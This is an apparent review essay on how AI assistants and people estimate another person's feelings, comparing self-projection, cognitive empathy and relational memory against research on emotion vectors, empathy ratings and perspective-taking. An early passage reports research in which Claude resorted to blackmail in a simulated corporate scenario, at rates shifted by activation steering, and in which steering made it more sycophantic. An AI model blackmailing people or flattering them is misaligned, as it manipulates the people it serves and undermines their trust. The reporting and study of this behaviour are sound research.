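*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes the procedure in detail. It starts with 205,200 short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across emotions. The resulting list of differences is the emotion's vector. If an activation averages 3.0 in stories about fear and 1.8 overall, its entry in the fear vector is 1.2. The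 researchers also removed patterns that appear in emotionally neutral text, since a raw vector can pick up features of the writing unrelated to emotion.

The main dimension along which the vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The vectors also affected behaviour, which researchers can steer by adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that Claude resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs of a simulated corporate scenario. Strengthening the "desperate" vector and suppressing the "calm" one raised this to 72%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 0%. Strengthening "loving" made the model more sycophantic.

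These experiments show that the vectors influence what Claude does, but not that it has emotions to project. Anthropic's researchers prefer to say that the model represents emotion concepts, which influence its behaviour. They also call these "functional emotions", but Goldenberg and Gross object to this phrase. In their view, an emotion reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation over a period of time, and a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned concept of fear. A learned concept may be enough for estimating Dana's feelings, and population-level prediction would use one.

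Hollowell's results fit this reading. He repeated the procedure on the base form of Gemma 2 27B, before any training as an assistant, and obtained a similar arrangement of emotions, with a correlation of 0.72 for pleasantness. A correlation of 0.48 was already present in the numbers the model assigns to each word or part of a word before it processes the context. In this model, at least, the concepts came from predicting text rather than from learning to play a caring assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. All three models were given stories written by language models, so the results may partly reflect how language models write about emotion.

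Finding an emotion in a model's activations does not show that the model relies on it, either. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, extracted eight emotion vectors from two Qwen models. A simple classifier given only a tweet's scores on these vectors could distinguish positive from negative tweets with about 89% accuracy for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. The researchers then removed the vectors from the models' activations and had the models classify tweets. Accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random directions with a comparable effect on the activations. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was smaller and not statistically significant. The models evidently could reach most of their answers without the emotion vectors.

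### The same representations for both speakers

To project its own emotions onto Dana, a model would need to represent her emotions in the same terms as its own. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found two sets of directions in Claude, one for the emotions of whoever is currently speaking and another for those of the other speaker. Claude used both sets whether the speaker was the assistant, the user or a character in a story. The researchers found no significant representations reserved for the assistant or for humans.

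Dana is the present speaker when she writes to the assistant and the other speaker when it replies. Because the model has a separate set of directions for each role, it can represent a calm assistant talking to a worried Dana. This matters because definitions of empathy often require the empathiser to know whose feeling it is. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this condition, taken from de Vignemont and Singer, to distinguish empathy from emotional contagion.

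Shared representations are weak evidence of how the model arrives at its estimate. Someone can measure two rooms with the same thermometer without working out one room's temperature from the other's. To show self-projection, researchers would have to find that Claude first evaluates the moved meeting as if it had happened to itself, and then attributes the result to Dana. Claude could use the same directions if it had instead learned from text how presenters usually react.

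Researchers could test for projection by steering the assistant to be calmer or more desperate during its own turn, leaving Dana's message unchanged, and asking it how she feels. If its estimate changed with its own state, that would be some evidence of projection, but not conclusive, because strengthening "desperate" might make the model more likely to mention desperation whatever the question. The behaviours described above, such as blackmail and sycophancy, are not estimates of anyone's feelings, so steering them doesn't show whether the model projects.

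It is also difficult to establish what the model's own reaction is. Williams describes a study by Ren and colleagues that put conversations into a model's context as though it had taken part in them, then asked which of two had made it happier. The answers were reasonably coherent across 56 models. Williams argues that such evidence does not distinguish pleasant or unpleasant states from role-play, or from judgements about which states somebody would be in. A model could answer by predicting how a typical assistant character would feel. It would then be estimating its own feelings by the same method it uses for other people's, and it would make little sense to say that it projects from one to the other.

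### How accurate are the estimates?

To test a model's accuracy, researchers have often treated the answer that most people give as the right one. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues generated stories for this purpose in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024). In one, Amy wants to attend a state college, although her parents prefer a private one. Each story specified the outcome, two of the character's appraisals and the character's emotion. The researchers hid one of these and asked what it was. For example, if Amy thinks she can influence the decision and the state college rejects her, does she feel joyful, frustrated, grateful or disappointed? They collected answers to 1,280 such questions from 567 people, about 20 for each question.

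For stories about goals and control, individual participants chose the same emotion as the majority 64% of the time, and Claude 3.5 did so 62% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. For stories about safety and expectedness, Claude 3.5 was better than people at inferring the outcome from the character's emotion and appraisals. It matched the majority on 89% of questions, compared with 76% for individual participants.

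A model that predicts what people in general would feel should do well on this measure. If three-quarters of people give the majority answer to every question, the average person scores 75%, while a model that has learned the typical answer scores 100%. The test also includes what Amy wants and how she sees her situation, which an assistant would have to discover about Dana. Amy is fictional, so no one can ask her how she felt. As with Houlihan's game-show players, a model can score well overall without being able to tell one person from another.

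Gandhi and colleagues also found that appraisal theory poorly predicted the majority's answers. In the stories about safety and expectedness, participants agreed with the emotions the researchers had assigned from theory only 41% of the time. Overturf's companion tables similarly assign emotions to combinations of appraisals, so he would need to check them against people's answers too.

An outside observer's judgment of what a real person feels is a weak substitute for that person's own answer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) points out that third parties often label datasets of emotional text, although the aim is to identify what the author felt, and that little research has systematically examined the limits of such labels. A label based on the text alone can reward a model for judging only the surface wording. "Thanks, noted" looks neutral to both an annotator and a model,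 so they would agree about what Dana feels and could both be wrong.

*Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL on moments when a person's recorded feeling differed from the emotion they displayed. GPT-5 identified the feeling correctly in 50% of cases and Qwen3-VL in 40%. Both often reported the displayed emotion instead. When the models were given records of how the person had appraised the situation, accuracy rose to 60% for GPT-5 and 51% for Qwen3-VL. When they were asked to work through the appraisals themselves, GPT-5's accuracy changed little, while Qwen3-VL's rose to 47%.

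GPT-5's shortfall therefore seems to come partly from missing information about the person, not just from too little reasoning. However, an appraisal record makes the task much easier, because knowing that someone considers an event bad for her already rules out many emotions. Even with the record, GPT-5 was wrong in four out of ten cases.

In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 information workers held 695 conversations with language models and rated how empathic the replies were. A language model then predicted these ratings for 672 of the conversations. It picked the correct level out of five 48.7% of the time, and the rank correlation between its predictions and the users' ratings was 0.369, where 1 would be perfect. Including conversational context in the prompt helped greatly. But participants' explanations mentioned expectations they had never expressed in the conversation,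 so a model that reads only the conversation has no information about them. Because participants rated the assistant's replies, the result does not show how well a model estimates feelings about events such as a moved meeting or a lost job.

### Do models assume that people share their preferences?

If a language model uses self-projection, its mistakes should lean towards its own preferences. But a model trained on human text will often report preferences like those of a typical person. When it predicts that Dana would dislike short notice, it could be projecting its own dislike or repeating what most people say. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by using events that the model and the typical person rate differently.

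Suppose a model rates an afternoon of filing 6 for itself on a scale from 1 to 7 (very happy). Most people rate it 3, but Dana, who finds filing soothing, rates it 5. If the model estimates 6 for Dana, that suggests projection, while an estimate of 3 suggests it is predicting what most people would feel. An estimate of 5, after Dana has mentioned that she likes repetitive work, would suggest that the model used that information. An estimate of 4 would be hard to interpret because it could come from a mixture of these methods. Researchers would therefore need to test many events and several models with different preferences to see whether each model's errors lean toward its own ratings.

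Gandhi and colleagues measured models' estimates of other people, while Ren and colleagues measured what models report about themselves. Testing for projection would require both measurements from the same model. Until that is done, it is reasonable to assume population-level prediction explains most of the agreement with human answers, because it does not require the model to have reactions of its own. Memory-induced sycophancy, described earlier, is the opposite error from projection, because the model adopts the user's opinion instead of attributing its own to her.

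### Empathy as other people perceive it

Most comparisons between language models and people have measured how empathic a reply seems. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025, *British Medical Bulletin*) reviewed 15 such studies. In 13 of them, raters judged a chatbot's replies to be significantly more empathic than those of doctors, nurses or other staff. Both exceptions were in dermatology. Across the 13 studies that the reviewers could combine, the average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen chatbot reply would seem more empathic than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

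The raters were stand-in patients, clinicians, students or laypeople, and none had asked the questions or received the replies as part of their own care. All the comparisons used written text, and 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales, often a single question. Most of the models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. A second review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found similar results in eight studies, but the two reviews share some material, including a well-known comparison of answers on a public forum. Clinicians in that comparison rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

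Part of the advantage may come from style. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) also found that raters preferred the models' messages, and that each model wrote in a predictable style, with characteristic punctuation, emojis and words. Length also seems to matter. In one study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, a chatbot's full answers about breast reconstruction seemed more empathic than the clinicians' answers, but the difference was not statistically significant for its brief answers.

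The same review reports that people in online emotional-support chats rated AI-assisted replies as more empathic than human ones, but this advantage disappeared once they learned AI had been involved. Telling someone where a reply came from cannot make the estimate behind it less accurate, so this is an even clearer reason to keep perceived empathy apart from accuracy. Among people, too, the ability to express empathy differs from the disposition to feel it. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found no relationship between how empathic participants said they were and how well they communicated empathy, as judged by language models.

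Asking the recipient is better than asking an observer, and the two can disagree widely. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared support seekers' ratings of whether they felt understood, accepted and cared for with outsiders' ratings. Median agreement with the seekers was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for trained experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The seekers mostly gave scores near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation for anyone else to match. Even so, an expert's view of an empathic reply is a poor guide to how the recipient experienced it.

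The users in *SENSE-7* rated seven aspects of empathy, including whether the assistant understood their emotions, understood their point of view and maintained continuity with what they had said before. Dana knows how she feels, so she could notice if a reply described her as calm when she was panicking. Suh and colleagues found that users particularly valued being understood and getting responses that suited them, and that one poor reply could substantially lower their rating of a whole conversation. The researchers ignored how the assistant produces its replies, because users can only observe what it writes.

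Users' ratings of a reply cannot show which method an assistant used to estimate their feelings. Suppose it writes to Dana, "An hour isn't much time to get ready. Shall I ask whether you can present last?" It might have imagined having only an hour to prepare, or used a profile of her sensitivities, a record of the client call, or a general expectation about presenters. Dana would give the same rating in each case because the words are the same. To tell the methods apart, an experimenter has to change what each one depends on and see whether the estimate changes.

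| What the experimenter changes | Method whose estimate should change |
|---|---|
| How the assistant itself reacts to schedule changes | Self-projection |
| What it knows about Dana's sensitivities | Cognitive empathy |
| Whether it can retrieve her reaction to a similar event | Relational memory |
| How the text it learned from describes presenters | Population-level prediction |

A single change would rarely show which method the assistant uses, because it can affect more than one. A new record of Dana's reactions may also improve a profile of her, and different training text may change both the assistant's own reactions and its expectations about people.

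*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a set-up that could support part of such an experiment. Each simulated user has a stable personality, long-term memories, a current crisis and particular needs, such as wanting to be understood, comforted or helped to act. The model under test talks to this user over many turns, while a judging agent checks its replies against explicit criteria. The score depends on whether the replies move the user in the direction she needs, how far they move her in total, and how steadily. If Dana wanted help with her slides, ten sympathetic messages might each look empathic but achieve very little.

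Researchers could give two simulated users the same crisis but different needs. A model that only predicted for people in general would start by treating them alike, while one that learned about each user would treat them differently as the conversation went on. But a language model writes the simulated users' personalities, drawing on features of real conversations. The simulated users may therefore behave more like people in text than real people do, which would make them easier for another language model to predict.

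## How accurate are people when they use each method?

Experiments with real people avoid the problem of simulated users, because the person whose feelings or opinions others are guessing can give the right answer. People can also use all three methods, and researchers can ask them to use a particular one. However, many of these experiments measure how well people predict opinions and tastes, so they are only an indirect guide to how accurately anyone could estimate Dana's mood.

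One experiment comes close to comparing the three methods side by side. It is one of the 25 that Eyal, Steffel and Epley report in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). Members of couples, who had been together for almost nine years on average, predicted how much their partners liked 37 activities, such as bowling, visiting family and doing the dishes. Different groups received different instructions:

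| Instruction | Closest method |
|---|---|
| Assume that your partner sees the world exactly as you do | Self-projection |
| Imagine what your attitudes would be if you were your partner | Cognitive empathy |
| Think about what your partner has done and said in the past | Relational memory |
| None | Whatever the participant would normally do |

Participants without instructions were off by an average of 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and those who imagined being their partner were off by 1.15. Participants who thought about the past did slightly worse than those who imagined being their partner. Neither difference was significant. Eyal and colleagues pooled the results for the self-projection instruction with those of six similar experiments. The instruction made people's predictions more like their own answers by 0.64 standard deviations, but changed their accuracy by only 0.09, which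 was not significant.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest difference because a typical group had only 30 to 40 people. The instructions also overlapped. A woman who imagines being her husband will almost certainly remember that he complained the last time they went bowling, and a man who recalls what his wife has said may fill the gaps with his own tastes. A developer can separate the methods more cleanly by deleting an agent's records or changing its sensitivities, so similar accuracy across instructions in this experiment does not mean that the methods would be equally accurate in an agent.

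### Projecting one's own reactions

Psychologists have usually treated projection as a mistake, since people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked when it is a good strategy. His participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average fellow graduate student or their own spouse. He developed a model of how much weight they should have given to their own attitudes and how much to anything else they knew about the target. In simplified form:

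prediction = w × own attitude + (1 − w) × other information

Suppose a colleague of Dana's would rate his own annoyance at the moved meeting 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Dana seems relaxed, so without projecting he would guess 2 for her. With equal weights, he predicts 4. If Dana's own rating is 5, he has projected too little, and a w of 0.75 would have given the right answer. If her rating is 3, he has projected too much, and w should have been 0.25.

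Among participants predicting the average consumer, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% of those predicting their peers and 24% of those predicting their spouses. Across all three groups, 65% would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes. Even some who overestimated how much others agreed with them would have benefited, because they had trouble finding other useful information and applying it consistently. In the example, the colleague's guess of 2 may be the problem, and projecting more would reduce its effect on his prediction.

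Hoch tested something very close to self-projection, but with attitudes instead of feelings. His results depend on the predictor being similar to the target, as students are to their classmates and spouses are to each other. A software assistant may not be similar to Dana at all, so its designers can learn little from the low rates of over-projection for peers and spouses. The method of finding the best weight would still work for an assistant if Dana and people like her had told it often enough how they felt.

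In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017) tested how well projection predicts feelings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Understand Others’ Minds, ‘Being’ Them Beats Reading Them*, 12 people in one experiment rated how each of 50 pictures, ranging from very negative to positive, made them feel while a webcam recorded their faces. Another 73 people then predicted these ratings. Some watched the recorded faces and others saw the pictures.

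The predictors who saw the pictures were substantially more accurate. People overestimated how much they could learn from a face and underestimated how similarly others react to the same thing. In another experiment, participants could choose between the two strategies, and they chose the pictures only about 48% of the time (Medical Xpress, 2017). Predictions based on the pictures were more accurate even when the people on camera had tried to make their reactions easy to read. In the last experiment, participants estimated how they themselves had felt a month earlier. They were more accurate when they looked at the pictures again than when they watched recordings of their own faces, though they had expected the opposite.

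This result supports the simulation theorists' reply about the coffee mug, that a simulation can fail because its input is wrong. Someone who sees the actual picture doesn't have to imagine it. But the two groups had different information as well as different strategies. A person who sees a photograph of an injury can use general knowledge to predict that it will upset others, without consulting her own reaction, so the experiments don't show that the more accurate group was projecting. The task was also fairly easy, because the pictures ranged from very negative to positive and almost everyone will rate the worst ones below the best ones. People's feelings about a moved meeting probably vary more.

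An assistant could see the same pictures but may not react to them as people do, so it could not copy the strategy if it worked through projection. It could still use the finding about information. An assistant that knows exactly what happened to Dana will probably do better than one that studies the wording of "Thanks, noted", particularly since it cannot see her face.

### When one's own mood gets in the way

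Hoch's participants projected lasting attitudes, but people also project what they are feeling at the time, which is called the emotional egocentricity bias. In *Right Supramarginal Gyrus Is Crucial to Overcome Emotional Egocentricity Bias*, Silani and colleagues (2013) used combinations of sights and touches to produce emotions in participants, then measured how much these emotions distorted their judgements of someone who felt differently. The first experiment confirmed the bias, and it grew substantially when the researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt an area on the right side of the brain, or when they presented the sights and touches for less time. People therefore seem to correct for their own feelings in a separate step that can fail.

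If people judge someone else's emotions differently when their own conflict than when they match, one possible reason is that situations in which two people feel different things are harder to judge. *Emotional Ego- and Altercentric Biases in High-Functioning Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes three studies that added a neutral condition, in which participants judged someone else's emotions without being involved. The studies evoked emotions with a ball game in which other players include or exclude someone. In all three studies, when participants were playing too, conflicting emotions affected their judgements of the other player's emotions.

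The bias also varies with age. Riva, Triscoli and colleagues (2016), in *Emotional Egocentricity Bias Across the Life-Span*, cite earlier evidence that it is larger in children than in young adults. A later study, which the University of Vienna summarises in *New paper on human emotional egocentricity published in Neurobiology of Aging*, found a larger bias in older adults than in young adults or adolescents. The study also suggests that the connections between the brain area Silani disrupted and areas that process sensation matter more than activity in that area alone.

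Overturf's formula for self-projection includes the agent's sensitivities but not its current mood, which is the source of error these experiments test. In his wider design, however, mood would still affect the projection, because low energy raises an agent's sensitivity to arousal. A tired agent that projected would judge Dana to be more agitated than it would after a rest, even though Dana had not changed. An assistant without moods would not make this mistake. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to Silani's experiment is the steering test described earlier.

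### Imagining being someone else

Most people think that taking another person's perspective helps them understand that person. Eyal and colleagues described one of eight tests of interpersonal understanding to each of 336 online workers and asked who would do better, people told to take the other person's perspective or people given no instructions. About 68% chose the perspective takers.

Fifteen experiments tested this belief with strangers. Participants identified emotions from photographs of faces, eyes and postures, distinguished real smiles from fake ones, or judged whether someone on video was lying. The main analysis covered 1,103 people, some of whom were told to imagine being the person in the picture or video. Those people took longer and said they tried harder to adopt the other's perspective, but they were less accurate than the control groups by an average of 0.26 standard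 deviations. In the first experiment, they identified an average of 17.9 of 24 faces correctly, compared with 19.1 for the control group.

Telling people to imagine being someone else did not consistently make them worse at understanding that person. In three experiments with the same videos of smiles, the instruction lowered the average score from 13.7 to 12.2 out of 20 in one and raised it from 12.4 to 14.1 in another. In the third, the difference was not significant. The evidence that the instruction gives no general advantage is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. Across 25 experiments that tested for an advantage, the pooled effect was slightly negative, at −0.23.

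Perspective taking did make people less egocentric, but that is not the same as making them more accurate. Four of the experiments included a story about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister then moves it to a red one. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. In one experiment, those told to imagine being Vicki gave the red container 28%, compared with 39% in the control group. The lower estimate is more accurate because Vicki knows less than the participant in this story. Hoch's results imply that when two people agree, setting aside one's own view makes a prediction worse. Experiments that compare buyers with sellers, or one political party with another, also build in a disagreement, so they make perspective taking look more useful than it is.

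Participants told to think especially hard, or to predict how most people would answer, were also not significantly more accurate than the control groups. Telling participants to consult their own feelings significantly lowered their accuracy in the one experiment that tested this with photographs of faces.

Eyal and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Gilin and colleagues in 2013, in which perspective taking did help participants identify generous partners for a game about dividing money. But the partners were hypothetical, and the researchers used their own judgements of the partners as the right answers.

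The experiments show that telling people to imagine being the other person adds little to what they already do. As Eyal and colleagues point out, the control participants were also trying to work out what someone else felt. The experiments do not show that knowing another person's sensitivities is useless, because the instruction gave participants no new knowledge about that person. Those who saw only a photograph of a stranger's face knew nothing else about the stranger, so they were using cognitive empathy with an almost empty profile.

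The same distinction may matter for language models. In the study of hidden feelings described earlier, GPT-5 improved more when it was given a record of a person's appraisals than when it worked through them itself. Telling an assistant to put itself in Dana's place is unlikely to help much if it learns nothing new about her.

### Asking the person

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues let some participants get new information by questioning their partners. They recruited 104 couples and asked one member of each to predict, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as a wish to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors used any strategy they liked. Others spent about five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life as if they were their partner. The rest spent about five minutes asking their partner about all of the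 statements, or only the odd-numbered or even-numbered ones. The partners then moved apart before the predictors gave their answers.

| What the predictor did | Average error, in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.43 | 14.45 |
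| Asked about odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Asking about everything reduced the error by 1.85 standard deviations compared with using any strategy, a very large effect. Imagining the partner's day increased it by 0.68. But predictors who had just heard their partner's opinion of every statement still got fewer than half of the ratings exactly right. They had to turn what they heard into numbers, and "I suppose I'm a bit old-fashioned" could be a 5 or a 6. Dana and the assistant would have the same difficulty with a question about how big an upheaval something was.

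This is probably the best available test of relational memory in people, because the predictors recalled what this particular person had said. But the test was very easy, since the memory was only minutes old, it matched the question exactly, and the predictor did not have to search for it among years of other conversations. The partner may also have tried to make their answer on the form consistent with the opinion they had just stated aloud, which would make asking look slightly better than it is. An assistant that retrieves something Dana said four months ago about a different meeting has a much harder task.

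Predictors who asked about half the statements improved on that half but did no better than the control group on the rest, because the researchers had chosen opinions that were largely unrelated to one another. For example, knowing that someone wants to live in Paris doesn't help predict her views on the police. People's reactions to a moved meeting and a moved phone call are presumably more closely related, but the researchers did not test this.

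The last column shows that all the groups were badly overconfident. Even the most accurate predictors thought they had about 15 answers right when they had fewer than 9. Accuracy varied greatly between groups, but confidence did not differ significantly, so predictors could not tell from their confidence whether they had used a good method. Eyal and colleagues write that imagining the partner's day increased confidence, but their statistical test does not support this. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a later review, similarly describes getting another's perspective directly as the most widely effective method, and finds that people largely cannot tell when they are using an effective one.

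People can talk with someone and still misjudge what that person thinks. In another of the 25 experiments, MBA students acted out a 20-minute performance appraisal between a manager who expected promotion and a partner in the firm who had doubts. Afterwards, each predicted how likely the other thought the promotion was. Their predictions were off by more than 20 percentage points on average, whether or not they had been told to take the other's perspective. Similarly, the assistant might not learn how Dana feels about the new time from a long chat about her slides unless it asked her.

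When the person concerned can't answer, somebody else's report may help. Eyal and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues in which participants predicted their own feelings about an upcoming event. Some learned details of the event, while others learned how another person had felt about it. Participants tended to believe the details would be more useful, but they made better predictions from the other person's report.

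This differs from relational memory in that the record was about somebody else and the participants were predicting their own feelings. Like projection, it works when people react alike. An assistant could do the equivalent by asking how other presenters took the same change. That could be better than projecting its own reaction, since the other presenters are at least human, but the assistant would not learn how Dana differs from them.

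### Familiarity and memory

Someone who has known a person for years should have many records to draw on. Eyal and colleagues had 80 people predict how their romantic partners and strangers they had just met would respond to 21 opinion statements. Without special instructions, the predictions correlated with the partners' answers at 0.33 and with the strangers' at 0.07. On average, participants got 4.64 answers exactly right for their partners and 3.40 for strangers, compared with 3 expected from choosing at random.

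Participants therefore predicted familiar people's answers more accurately, but the experiment does not show why. Partners tend to hold similar opinions, so some of the advantage could come from projection. Participants' predictions resembled their own answers more closely for partners (0.36) than for strangers (0.19). To separate the effects of memory and similarity, researchers would need to test pairs who know each other well but disagree, and strangers who agree.

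Couples were more accurate about activities than about opinions. In two experiments that used the list of 37 activities, uninstructed participants' predictions correlated with their partners' ratings at 0.64 and 0.68. This may be because a person sees her partner wash dishes or play tennis many times but seldom hears his views on police powers. If so, the length of a relationship matters less than whether it has produced records on the relevant subject. An assistant that scheduled Dana's meetings for three years would learn little about her feelings if she only ever replied politely.

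In 2007 Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues tested two people with amnesia who had lost their episodic memory, the ability to recall particular events from their own lives. Both did about as well as healthy people on theory-of-mind tests, which measure how well someone understands others' thoughts and feelings. They evidently did not need to recall past events to work out what somebody was thinking or feeling.

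Tests of this kind mostly use invented characters or strangers, so nobody taking them has memories of the people involved. They therefore don't show whether the two patients could have predicted how a sister or an old friend would react. Even if the patients could, that would not show that records were never needed, because a person can remember that her sister hates surprises after forgetting every event she learned it from. An agent could likewise delete its records of Dana and keep the profile it had learned from them. A better comparison for the assistant would be a patient predicting the reactions of someone she had met only after losing her memory.

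Human memory is also selective about feelings. Spriggs (2021), in *The Influence of Empathy on Episodic Memory for Emotional Details*, found in two studies that people who scored high on empathy remembered more emotional details from written stories than people who scored low. With video monologues, high scorers did not remember more emotional details than low scorers, but they remembered fewer unemotional ones. Spriggs measured recall, not how accurately people predicted anyone's feelings. An assistant that stores Dana's exact words would avoid this selectivity.

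## Which method works in situations the agent has not met?

A situation can be new to an agent in several ways, and a method that copes with one may fail at another. For example, an assistant that has worked with Dana for a year will still meet events unlike any in its records, and colleagues it has never dealt with. Overturf therefore oversimplifies when he claims, in Scuttle Labs' *How to give AI agents a real value function*, that his design generalises to situations it has never seen.

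### Four kinds of novelty

The situation can be new even though the agent knows the person. Dana might be about to negotiate a contract with an important client, which she has not done since the assistant began keeping records. The person can also be new. Omar might join the company on Monday and have a meeting moved on Tuesday. A person the agent knows well can change, so the agent's profile and records describe how she used to react. Someone can also react to a feature of the situation that the agent cannot represent. Dana might dread an awards ceremony because everyone will be looking at her, and none of the eight elements in the Emotional Genome represents public attention.

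| | Self-projection | Cognitive empathy | Relational memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New situation, known person | Gives an estimate, but a good one only if she reacts as the agent would | Works if the agent has learned the sensitivities involved | Works only if a record is similar enough |
| New person, familiar situation | Works if the person resembles the agent | Has no profile and must borrow one | Has no records of the person and must borrow other people's |
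| Known person who has changed | Nothing it uses goes out of date | Wrong until new observations outweigh old ones | Wrong with an old record, right with a new one |
| Reaction the features cannot express | Fails if the agent's own reactions use the same features | Fails however much data the agent has | Can work if the agent stored the reaction and can find it |

In the negotiation, self-projection and cognitive empathy have an advantage over relational memory because they can give an estimate for any event the assistant can describe. Relational memory can draw only on past events such as a moved meeting or a failed laptop. Self-projection will still be wrong if Dana cares more than the assistant about what is at stake. Cognitive empathy corrects for this if earlier events have revealed Dana's relevant sensitivities.

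Self-projection is the only one of the three methods that the assistant can use unchanged on its first day with Omar. It may still be inaccurate, because nothing is yet known about whether Omar resembles the assistant. Cognitive empathy needs a profile of him, so the assistant has to start with another one, such as its own or an average one. Relational memory can likewise start with memories of other people. Dana's reaction to a moved meeting is some evidence of how Omar would react, and the reactions of twenty colleagues would be better evidence.

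When Dana's reactions change, self-projection doesn't become outdated, because it never used any information about her. It can become accurate by luck if she grows as calm as the assistant. A profile averaged over all her past reactions will be slow to reflect the change. Relational memory can adapt faster because one recent record is enough to change its estimate, but one unusually good day will also change it.

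The change can be abrupt. In Overturf's wider design, an agent that loses a close bond has less power and more arousal from then on, and recovers more slowly from stress. If people are at all like this, a profile that was accurate in March could be badly wrong in April. Other changes are slower. *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want* (Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan, 2016) describes people's tastes as uncertain beliefs that they revise when they learn what others prefer. Tastes tend to move towards those of other people even when nobody rewards conformity. If Dana joins a team that thrives on last-minute changes, the assistant might reasonably expect, before it has any record of it, that she will mind them less in a few months.

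Both methods that calculate a reaction from the eight elements fail for the ceremony, because the assistant cannot multiply public attention by a sensitivity, whether its own or Dana's, if it never recorded public attention as part of the event. A human colleague who also hates being looked at could do better with self-projection, because his reactions are not limited to a list of features and he might feel uneasy without knowing why. Relational memory can still work if the assistant stored what Dana said after an earlier ceremony, "I hated everyone staring at me", because those words record her reaction even though the eight elements do not.

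### Where the errors come from

For self-projection, the error in each element follows directly from the multiplication:

error = value of the situation × (agent's sensitivity − the person's sensitivity)

For the moved meeting, the assistant's error on arousal was 0.7 × (0.4 − 0.9) = −0.35. More records about Dana would not change this error, because the calculation uses nothing the assistant knows about her. The error is small only if the two sensitivities are close or the situation barely involves that element.

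A fitted profile does improve with data. The standard way to fit one is ordinary least squares, which chooses the sensitivities that make the squared differences between predicted and observed reactions as small as possible. Bach (2025), in *Learning Theory from First Principles*, a textbook on the mathematics of machine learning, derives its expected squared error when the model has the right form:

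expected squared error = σ² × d ÷ n

Here n is the number of observed reactions and d is the number of sensitivities. The noise, σ², is how much the person's reaction to the same event varies from one occasion to another. The ratio d ÷ n appears because a model with d adjustable numbers can fit that share of the noise in n observations, and the noise it fits carries over into later predictions. If there are as many sensitivities as observations, the model can reproduce every past reaction exactly, including variation caused by something temporary, such as a bad night's sleep.

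Suppose the assistant predicts how good or bad Dana finds an event from eight weighted features, and that σ is 0.2. After 16 observations, the expected squared error is 0.04 × 8 ÷ 16 = 0.02, so a typical error is its square root, about 0.14. After 64 observations, the typical error is about 0.07. Four times as much data halves the error, however many features there are. Bach also proves that, without further assumptions about the weights, no other method can guarantee a smaller error.

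Bach's formula is for predictions about the situations in which the agent collected its data. New situations are harder to predict. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, assumes that old and new situations are random draws from the same source, and shows that no method can then guarantee an error below σ² × d ÷ (n − d + 1). With 16 observations of Dana, this raises the typical error from 0.14 to 0.19. With 64, it makes almost no difference. New situations therefore add the most error when the agent has only a few more observations than weights.

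These formulas leave out the error that remains when the model has the wrong form. If Dana's reactions don't follow a weighted sum of the eight features, even the best possible weights will miss by some amount, and the total becomes roughly:

expected squared error ≈ misfit + σ² × d ÷ n

More observations shrink only the second term, the error from noise. The assistant can reduce the misfit by adding features, but this increases d. With 40 features instead of eight, the typical error from noise after 64 observations would be 0.16 instead of 0.07. The Emotional Genome uses a much more rigid formula. Each of its multipliers affects only one element, so an agent can learn them one at a time from few observations, but the misfit may be large.

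Mourtada's analysis shows that collecting more of the same data cannot fix some gaps. If two features always occur together, the agent can learn only their combined effect. Suppose short notice and presenting have always occurred together for Dana, and her reaction each time was −0.7. Short notice might account for −0.6 and presenting for −0.1, or the other way round. Both explanations fit every record. When someone moves her dentist's appointment at short notice, the first predicts −0.6 and the second −0.1. Seeing her reaction to one moved appointment would help the assistant choose between them, whereas a thousand more short-notice presentations would not.

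A similar but milder problem occurs when past events barely involved a feature. If the assistant has seen Dana only in situations with a power value of 0.1, an error of 0.03 in measuring her reaction becomes an error of 0.3 in her estimated sensitivity. In a negotiation with a power value of 0.9, the prediction of her reaction would then be off by 0.27, nine times the measurement error.

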